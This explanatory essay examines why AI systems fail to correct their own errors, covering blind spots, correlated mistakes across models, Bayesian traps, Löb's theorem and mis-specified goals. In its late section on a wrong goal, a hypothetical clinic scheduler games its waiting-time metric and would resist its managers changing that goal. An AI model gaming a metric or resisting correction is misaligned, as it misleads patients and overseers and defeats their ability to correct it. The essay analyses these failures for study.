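For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is in the user's message, but 21% of the time when the error is in its own turn, has a blind spot of 65%. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning. The problems ranged from trivial sums to multi-step competition maths. Since the models could often correct the same error in the user's message, they must have had the necessary knowledge in those cases.

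But the two versions also differ in what the model has to do next. It has to reply to a user's message, but it can stop after giving its own answer, as it does in Tsui's example with 1 + 1. The test therefore partly measures whether a model will go back to a finished answer, which is different from the lenient ratings that Khullar and colleagues found.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used in training. People usually write polished example answers that don't include a mistake and its correction. In several common sets of these examples, the median answer contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that might signal a correction. In two sets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets reduced its blind spot by 76%.

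Adding "Wait" after the error worked even better, reducing the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. However, every problem in the benchmark starts with an error, so the result doesn't show how often the same prompt would make a model abandon a right answer.

Using planted errors also exaggerates the problem. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they were able to correct at least that share. For the rest, they may have lacked the knowledge, or putting the error in a user's message may not have been enough to prompt a correction.

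Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own turn. This is consistent with the finding that extra reasoning failed to remove the bias in ratings, because a model can learn to catch mistakes while working on a problem and still rate the finished result too highly.

### When one error leads to another

Exact records help a system locate an error, but they can also cause new errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number. At each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet without written reasoning, even the best of the seven models in the main test had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn.

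To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured how well the models did on turn 100. To avoid penalizing a model for carrying an old error forward, they counted a turn as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. If the total should have been 50 but the record showed 40, a model that added 7 and wrote 47 got full credit.

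The models made more new errors when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from training models to predict text, since the most likely continuation of text full of mistakes is another mistake. Larger models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy still fell as the researchers added them.

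The size of the problem may depend on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter that only had to go up by one stayed reliable over a long task. It attributes the difference between the counter and the running-total task to the lookup and two-digit addition that the running total required.

Asking the models to verify each answer didn't fully solve the problem. Removing earlier turns from the context helped, and so did reasoning. Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Training that rewards right answers may also have weakened their tendency to continue patterns in the context.

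### What happens inside the model

Researchers have begun to trace some of these failures to particular parts of a model. Tsui compared the internal activity of two small models when an error was in their own turn and when it was in the user's. Tsui then subtracted the average difference while a model was processing its own error, so that its internal state was closer to the one it has when the error is the user's. In most of the tests, the model then corrected more errors. Adding "Wait" produced almost none of this change in internal state, so it probably works through a different mechanism.

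In *The Validation Gap* (2025), Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues studied a simpler failure, in which a model can calculate the right answer but doesn't use it when checking. They gave four small models short problems with worked solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." They changed one of the 13s to 16 in some solutions and both in others.

The four models were much worse at detecting an error when a solution contained two wrong numbers rather than one. The researchers tested them on pairs of solutions, one flawed and one sound, and counted a success only if the model judged both correctly. The weakest model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, succeeded on about 60% of pairs when the flawed solution had one wrong number, but only 12% when it had two. Yet all four models always gave the right sum when they had to complete the equation themselves.

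The models missed the error because of the order in which they process information. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. In these models, the check took place mainly in the middle layers, where certain components compared the two written numbers. The correct sum appeared only in higher layers, too late for the check to use. Both written numbers were 16, so the solution passed.

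When the researchers copied information from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back to layer 1, the model detected most of the repeated errors. Writing out the sum before judging the solution might have a similar effect, because the model would then process the result starting from its first layer. This could be one reason written reasoning helps with checking. But the study tested only one-digit addition in models with fewer than four billion parameters, and larger models may check their work differently.

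### What a fresh context can fix

The simplest remedy for leniency is to have the model check its work in a new conversation. In the coding test by Khullar and colleagues, this raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.99. It also removes earlier mistakes from view, which helped in the running-total task. However, a new conversation uses more computing power than a follow-up question, because the system can't reuse its processing of the original conversation.

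The benefit will be smaller when the model doesn't know how to find the error. In Tsui's test with real mistakes, around nine out of ten went uncorrected even when they seemed to come from a user. A new conversation can also leave out something the checker needs, such as the reason for an unusual choice in the code. It wouldn't have helped with the two matching 16s either, because the same comparison would miss the error wherever the solution appeared.

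### Errors that every check misses

A shared error is a mistake that several checks all miss for the same reason. Even a small proportion of shared errors can make further checks almost useless beyond a certain point.

Suppose that one check misses 37% of errors, the same share that a student working alone missed in Panko's spreadsheet experiment. If five checks are independent, the share of errors that all of them miss is

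0.37⁵ ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7%. Now suppose instead that a tenth of all errors are invisible to every check, and that each check has a 30% chance of missing any of the others. A single check still misses 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 37%. But five checks miss

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30⁵ ≈ 0.102,

or 10.2%.

| Number of checks | Missed if all checks are independent | Missed if a tenth of errors are invisible |
|---|---|---|
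| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 10.0% |

You couldn't tell which column applied by measuring only how good one check was. Faster checking wouldn't help with the invisible tenth of errors, because h in the earlier c/h formula is zero for them.

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s. To make a critical system safer, they can have separate teams write the same program, then run all the versions and use the majority's answer. This works well if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in a 1986 experiment. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million random inputs.

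Each program was very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the inputs, at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened only about 130 times, given how often each program failed. Some parts of the problem were easier to get wrong than others, so programmers working separately made mistakes in the same places.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

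Copies of a single AI model have much more in common than those student programmers did. In the running-total task, taking the majority answer from several attempts by the same model improved results only slightly. Different models often make the same mistakes too, so using several of them doesn't fully solve the problem.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In results from 71 models on questions with three wrong options, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In results from 349 models on questions that usually had nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

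This limits how many errors people can find by comparing answers. Suppose a second model is also wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and somebody investigates every disagreement. An error stays hidden only if both models choose the same wrong option. If they do so on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, 30% of the first model's errors stay hidden. If they chose among three wrong options at random, about 17% would stay hidden.

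Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also tended to agree more, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. A developer who adds the most accurate second model available may therefore gain less independence than expected. But a less accurate model wouldn't necessarily be a better checker, because it makes more errors overall.

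Shared errors also affect how AI judges mark other models' work. In the same study, researchers used one model as the judge and marked other models' answers against its own. The judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

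However, models can choose the same wrong option without processing the question in the same way. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so random choice is a poor baseline. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this using how often other models gave the same wrong answer to each question. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. On their scale, 0 means that a pair shares failures about as often as this baseline predicts, and 1 means that it shares them as often as possible.

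They also estimated how differently two models produce text by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. Two answers share many patterns if they compress much better together than separately. The researchers adjusted for how often each character appeared, so that they measured only patterns in the order of the characters. The most similar pairs of models scored 0.167 for shared failures, and the most different scored 0.086, about half as much. Sorting the pairs by how different their answers were in meaning made almost no difference to these scores.

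This suggests that a well-chosen second model could avoid some shared errors. But Tieman and Markou measured how often models fail together, and didn't test whether one model could find another's mistakes. The link was also fairly weak, and even the most different pairs shared more failures than the baseline predicted.

Adding more models doesn't guarantee that one of them will be right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If each model independently had a 50% chance of missing each question, the chance of even one such question would be about one in ten million. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option. Some of these "errors" could be faults in the answer key, like those in FrontierMath.

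### Checking by a different method

Even a mediocre check can catch more of the remaining errors than many repetitions of the same check if it works differently. In the example where a tenth of errors are invisible, five checks leave 10.2% of errors undetected. A sixth check of the same kind reduces this only to 10.1%, while a different kind of check that catches half of the remaining errors reduces it to 5.1%.

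For some calculations, a program can get a useful new check on its answer by running again on different inputs. The computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how in 1990, in work on what they called self-correcting programs. Suppose a program P should compute 3x modulo 101, the remainder when 3x is divided by 101, for whole numbers x from 0 to 100. P gives the wrong answer for 5% of these inputs, and nobody knows which.

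Running P again on the same input would just repeat any mistake. Instead, a user can choose a random number r from 0 to 100 and compute

P(x + r) − P(r),

again taking remainders modulo 101. If P is right both times, the result is

3(x + r) − 3r = 3x.

For example, suppose x is 20 and P gives 61 instead of 60. If r is 47, the user runs P on 67 and 47 instead of on 20. The right answers are 100 and 40, and their difference is 60, which is the right answer for 20.

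Because r is random, each of the two inputs is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Each therefore has a 5% chance of being one that P gets wrong, so the chance that at least one answer is wrong is no more than 10%. The user can repeat this with five independently chosen values of r and take the majority answer. The majority can be wrong only if at least three of the five trials are wrong, which has a probability of at most

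10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or less than 1%. This holds for every x, including the ones that P gets wrong. It takes ten runs of P instead of one, so it is a case where a fast machine really can use its speed to make fewer errors.

The method depends on P being right most of the time. If P computes 4x for every input instead of 3x, each trial gives

4(x + r) − 4r = 4x.

For x = 20, every trial gives 80 instead of 60, whatever r is. The five trials always agree, and running more would not change that, but the answer is wrong for every input except 0. A user who took agreement as evidence of accuracy would trust this program more than the one that was wrong 5% of the time, because that program's trials would sometimes disagree.

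The guarantee is mathematically proven, so it is stronger than anything researchers have shown for fresh contexts or second models. But it applies only to problems whose answers are related in a known way, as 3(x + r), 3r and 3x are. A language model could reword a question about a drug's side effects and compare its answers, but there is no formula for how often a wrong answer would pass this check. If the model had learned a false claim about the drug, it might repeat the claim however the question was worded.

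The user of P can detect the 4x error with one fact from outside the program. Three times 1 is 3, but all the trials for x = 1 give 4. Whenever the trials for each x all agree, the corrected answers must all be the same multiple of x, so one known answer is enough to show whether that multiple is right.

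## Which errors can a system not reach by its own reasoning?

Checking against one known answer can expose a program that multiplies by 4 instead of 3, but only if somebody knows the answer and the user is willing to believe it. A system may have ruled out the truth from the start, or it may avoid the test that would reveal it. For some questions, nobody has a test. A system can also be right about all the facts and still have the wrong goal.

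### Beliefs that evidence cannot move

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the belief is true.

Suppose a hospital's AI is investigating an outbreak caused by a contaminated batch of saline, but it initially gives that explanation a probability of one in a million. Each test result is ten times as likely if the saline is the cause as if it isn't, and the results are independent. Six results multiply the odds by a million, which makes them about even. After three more, the AI is 99.9% sure.

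If the AI starts at zero, multiplying by ten still gives zero, so no number of results will change its conclusion. Any starting probability above zero is much less of a problem. An AI that began at one in a trillion would need only six more results to reach even odds, and a fast laboratory could produce those in an afternoon. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid zero probabilities "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

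A system can break this rule without anyone deciding it should. Leaving the saline off its list of possible causes has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. The diagnostic program that looked for a broken component when the fault was a stray drop of solder had this problem.

### An agent that never runs the test

Even a system that gives every possibility a probability above zero can keep a false belief forever if it expects testing that belief to be disastrous. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives each a starting probability above zero, and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI because it would need unlimited computing power, which also means that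 its failures can't come from thinking too slowly.

Leike and Hutter pick an arbitrary routine and give AIXI a strong initial belief that if it ever departs from the routine, it will enter a hell where it receives a reward of 0 at every step from then on. The belief doesn't change what AIXI expects to happen while it follows the routine.

Suppose the agent gives this hell a probability of 91% and an ordinary world 9%, and that rewards range from 0 to 1. While it follows the routine, both worlds predict the same observations, so the 91% never changes. The most it can expect from a departure is

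0.91 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.09.

A system that expects an average reward of 0.2 from the routine will keep to it, even if departing would actually have earned 1 at every step. A single departure that earned any reward would have reduced the 91% to zero.

The routine can be very bad. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent has to predict a sequence of bits and follows a routine that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. Yet the agent learns to predict the rewards from its own actions accurately. Its mistake is about actions it never takes, so anyone who compared its predictions with its results would find nothing wrong.

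People can get stuck in the same way. Someone who had a severe peanut allergy as a child may have outgrown it, but they can't find out by avoiding peanuts, and it would be reckless to eat one to check. They need a safer test, such as one under a doctor's supervision.

Leike and Hutter chose this starting belief to cause trouble, and they regard it as unnatural. They also mention an exception. A Bayesian agent that plans far enough ahead eventually behaves optimally in a certain class of environments where it can always recover from a mistake. The danger is greatest where some actions can't be undone, because the agent then has good reason to take such threats seriously.

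Deliberate exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, according to their probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. The agent above would pick the ordinary world about once in eleven tries, and might then leave the routine. But if the hell were real, leaving the routine would put the agent in it. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent called BayesExp that has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

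In *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, an online discussion of the result, one participant proposed a learning phase in which a human operator overrides the agent and forces it to try things. This would correct the belief in the example, but not a belief that the punishments begin only when the learning phase ends.

### Why a system cannot certify all its own proofs

A system might try to avoid hidden errors by proving that its reasoning is sound. Write □P for "the system can prove P". A system that trusted its own proofs would accept, for every statement P,

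□P → P,

or "if I can prove P, then P is true". This looks harmless. But in 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb showed that a system of rules that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove □P → P only when it can already prove P. With ⊢ for "the system proves", Löb's theorem is:

if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

A system that accepts the principle for every statement accepts it for the statement 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it proves that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't accept the principle for every statement.

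The proof uses a sentence S that means "if the system can prove S, then P". Gödel had shown how to write such self-referring sentences in arithmetic. The proof assumes that the system proves □P → P.

1. If the system can prove S, it can also prove that it can prove S, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together, these give it a proof of P. The system can follow this argument, so it proves □S → □P.
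2. Combining this with □P → P, it proves □S → P.
3. But □S → P is exactly what S means, so the system has now proved S.
4. Since it has proved S, it can prove □S, and step 2 then gives it P.

A system can still find particular errors. It can check any given proof line by line and reject it if a line divides by zero. It can also notice that it has proved both a statement and its opposite, which shows that something is wrong with its rules. According to the online discussion *AI reflection problem*, a system can confirm each proof it is given but can't establish in advance that every proof it might produce has a true conclusion.

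The advance guarantee that every proof will be right matters most when an AI replaces itself with an improved version, because it can't delay the replacement until it has checked each of the new version's proofs. One way around this is to show that the new version can prove only what the old one could. *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, a post about whether people could rely on an AI's reasoning in untested situations, describes a program called Milawa that does this. Milawa starts with a small proof checker and swaps it for a more powerful one if given a proof that the new checker accepts only theorems the old one could have accepted. The part of the program that makes the swap never changes, so no checker has to verify it.

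However, this only guarantees that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the original rules allowed a false theorem, later versions may accept it too. An AI can also be confident in its own reasoning without a proof, for example because of its track record, but then it has to allow for the chance that it is wrong.

### A program that an accurate AI cannot judge

The computer scientists Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use related ideas to prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. Their definitions are strict:

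- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know" as often as it likes.
- A group of people trust a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption can rest on good evidence or bad.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

One of the tasks is to decide whether a given program stops on every input. For any AI system A, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program they call Gödel_program. Its input is another program, P, and a record of A examining P. If the record isn't genuine, or doesn't end with A concluding that P always stops, Gödel_program stops immediately. Otherwise, it runs P on that same input, waits for the result, and gives a different one.

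If A is accurate, Gödel_program always stops, because it runs P only when A has concluded that P always stops.

But an accurate A can never report that Gödel_program always stops. Suppose it did, and someone gave Gödel_program its own code and the record of A's verdict. Gödel_program would have to run itself on that input and then return a different result from its own, which is impossible. It would instead keep calling itself forever, so A's verdict would be false. An accurate A therefore has to give some other answer, even though people who trust its accuracy can conclude in a few lines that the program always stops.

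This depends heavily on what "trust" allows people to do. A could also prove that *if* it is accurate, then Gödel_program always stops. The people go further only because they assume, without proof, that A is accurate. If they are wrong about A, they may be wrong about the program too.

The problem is also aimed at one particular system. If someone asks Ann, "Will you answer no to this question?", both yes and no are wrong answers. If she says nothing, the right answer is no, and everyone except Ann can say so without being better at reasoning than she is. Similarly, a second AI that trusted A could solve A's problem as easily as a person could. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is generally superior. They also point out that training A to handle its Gödel_program doesn't help for long, because the new version of A has a new Gödel_program.

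The conflict disappears under a looser definition of human-level reasoning, such as doing as well as people on nearly all problems, because failing on one contrived program would no longer matter. Relaxing accuracy helps less. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that answer with probabilities, which may differ from the true ones by up to 0.25. For any such system that always finishes its work, there is a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time but on which the system always abstains. This version still requires the system to be roughly right about every program on which it gives an answer, so the theorem doesn't rule out a human-level system that is badly wrong about one program in a billion.

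In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Panigrahy and Sharan used "safety" to mean never making a false claim and "AGI" to mean always matching or exceeding human ability. A reader who took those words in their everyday sense could easily have thought the theorem proved much more than it did.

The most important detail for self-correction is that A can answer "don't know". If it does, it has missed a truth but hasn't made an error, so it has nothing to correct.

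Another version of the theorem concerns speed. For any time limit, people who trust A can give a short proof that a particular program won't stop within the limit. A has to answer "don't know" about that program unless A runs for nearly the whole limit. If the limit is a billion billion steps, a machine that takes a billion steps a second would need about 32 years. A machine a thousand times faster would need about twelve days, but a limit a thousand times longer would bring that back to 32 years.

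### Questions without a test

Some fact would settle each of these cases, but in parts of philosophy, people disagree even about what would count as evidence.

Newcomb's problem is a well-known example. You can take a closed box, or take it along with an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. People who take one box average $990,000, and people who take both average $11,000. Defenders of taking both argue that the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed box would have. Both sides accept the averages, so a fast computer wouldn't settle the dispute by simulating the game a billion times.

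Newcomb's problem came up in a discussion of *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026). Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is a science much like the others. In his view, it has its own methods, but they aren't fundamentally different, and most of its progress comes from small contributions by thousands of people. If he is right, an AI that could automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small parts of a problem at once.

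The computer engineer Wei Dai disagrees that philosophy is just another science. If it were, he asks, why would we have at least rough formal accounts of how science and mathematics work, but nothing similar for philosophy? Another participant thought that philosophy could progress like a science, but that it was unusually easy to get stuck on a wrong answer, because contradictions are harder to spot than in mathematics and observations rarely expose mistakes.

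In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Dai had raised the more basic question of whether a differently built mind could see that its starting assumptions were wrong. His example was an AI that uses a "universal prior", which spreads its initial probability over all the computer programs that could have produced its observations. This covers a very wide range of possible worlds, but gives no probability to a world that no program could produce. For example, the AI could never come to believe that it had found a halting oracle, a device that correctly tells you whether any given program will ever stop, because Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. A person would think such a device very unlikely, but might start to believe in it after seeing it answer enough hard questions correctly.

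Some replies defended the AI. One participant thought that priors hardly matter because experience soon outweighs them. The hospital example shows that this is true of small probabilities but not of zeros. Another suggested that the AI would make good predictions anyway, since it would discard any program that predicted a mistake the oracle didn't make.

A third reply questioned whether the AI would be wrong at all. It described a device that reports whether a program can be *proved* to stop, using a proof with fewer than some astronomically large number of steps. An ordinary program could do that, given enough time, so the universal prior allows for it. Yet all the computing power in the universe might not be enough to distinguish the device from a true halting oracle. Somebody then suggested testing the device on a program that stops only if the device's rules can't prove that it will.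 But the tester would have to guess which rules the device used, and could never be sure of having tried them all. So it isn't clear that the person who believes in the oracle has seen something the AI has missed, and they may just have started with different assumptions.

Dai also wondered why people can question their assumptions, when evolution had no obvious reason to give them that ability. Perhaps nearly all minds can do it, or perhaps it was a side effect or luck. One reader replied with a parody about astronomy, since evolution didn't need people to see distant galaxies either. Eyes that can spot predators in the dark can also see stars, and something similar may be true of philosophy. Eight years later, another reader suggested that most minds might have philosophical skills but reach ideas specific to their own kind. If so, an AI could be good at philosophy and still not share our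 conclusions.

Developers could test how an AI reasons even when they can't test its conclusions. *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* suggests planting bad patterns of reasoning in an AI's memory to see whether it finds and rejects them. It also suggests keeping records like those of a truth maintenance system, so that the AI can withdraw every conclusion it drew from a method that turns out to be bad.

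But the developers can plant only patterns they already recognise as bad. Some kinds of bad philosophy might also be too rare to show up in testing. If one kind affected 1 problem in 10,000, a test of 1,000 problems would have about a 10% chance of including any cases. An AI that worked on a million problems would encounter about a hundred cases.

### A wrong goal

Suppose a clinic's managers want patients to be seen sooner, and give their scheduling program the goal of reducing the average waiting time in its records. Canceling an appointment and booking a new one resets the recorded wait to zero, so the program does this repeatedly. The recorded average falls from 20 days to 5, while patients actually wait 40.

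The program can correct many errors. If it wrongly predicted that a new booking took a week to restart the clock, it would soon learn that the clock restarts at once, and it would then get the average even lower. It might also have accurate information that the managers want shorter real waits, but that gives it no reason to stop. If the managers offered to change its goal, it would predict that the recorded average would go back up to 20 days, which would be a mistake by its present goal.

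Some writers don't expect greater intelligence to fix a wrong goal. Dai writes that a utility maximiser, an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected score, wouldn't try to work out what it ought to value and wouldn't be persuaded by anyone else's answers. It can be wrong about how to get a high score, but it has no standard for judging the scoring itself.

People seem to change their goals by thinking about them. A student might train for ten years to be a doctor because it would make their parents proud, then realise within a month of starting work that they hate it. An AI whose goals were vague or conflicting, as people's are, might also revise them. It could notice, for instance, that it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. But checking for consistency alone wouldn't help the scheduling program, because its goal is already consistent.

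It's also hard to tell whether reflection has corrected a goal or only changed it. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Dai argues that people are too flawed to build very powerful AI safely and need a long period to fix their flaws first. His hope that this would work rests mainly on the moral and philosophical progress people seem to have made so far. One reader replied that reflection could easily go wrong, partly because the ideas someone meets first affect what they think of later ones.

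That reader compared reflection to finding the prime factors of an enormous number. A person quickly finds 2 and 7, then runs a good program for a hundred years without finding any more. They have done everything that could reasonably be expected, but they have missed other factors. Somebody then hypnotises them into thinking that the answer is 2 × 2, and they are grateful for the new information.

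A number has the same prime factors however anyone looks for them, but the right goal may depend on how one looks for it. On one view, associated with the philosopher David Hume, you should value whatever you would value after a process of reflection that you endorse, so there is nothing further for the process to miss. The main question is whether there is a right goal independent of anyone's reflection. If there is, reflection may fail to find it. If there isn't, an AI could reflect indefinitely and reach a goal that people would hate, without having made an error by its own standard.

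The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a different approach, which is to build machines that try to do what people want but start out uncertain what that is. The scheduling program would then treat the managers' instruction as evidence of what they wanted. Suppose it initially put the probability at 1% that the managers cared more about real waits than recorded ones, and that each complaint from a manager was ten times as likely if they did as if they didn't. Two independent complaints would raise the probability to about 50%, and a third to 91%.

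This turns an error about goals into an error about facts, which evidence can correct. But the program must already assign some probability to the right interpretation, because complaints can't raise a probability of zero. It also doesn't evaluate the higher goal of doing what the managers want. If what they want is a mistake, the program will learn to carry it out more accurately. This is close to Dai's worry that people aren't safe models for a powerful AI to copy.

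### Could a superintelligence believe that 2 + 2 = 5?

Yudkowsky thinks people could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5 if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that work.

One reader found this horrifying and hard to picture. The AI would have to work around the belief in every calculation, and then either overlook these workarounds when it examined its own thinking or have a false but convincing reason for them. It would then have to adjust other beliefs to fit that reason. If it put two apples next to two more and counted four, it would have to explain the missing apple. When people or other AIs pointed out the mistake, it would have to argue with them or change the subject, while reasoning brilliantly about everything else.

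The reader worried that if such a mind is possible, people can reason their way to the truth only if they were lucky enough to start in the right place. Someone who began with wrong beliefs that supported one another would have no way out. Another participant thought the reader had set an impossibly high standard and despaired at not meeting it, which had no bearing on what people should do.

The objection shows that protecting the belief would take a lot of work, but not that it would be impossible. Leike and Hutter's agent illustrates one possible method. An AI that expected a disaster if it counted two pairs of apples would never count them, so it would never need to explain the missing apple. But it would also have to avoid counting many other things, such as the wheels on a car.
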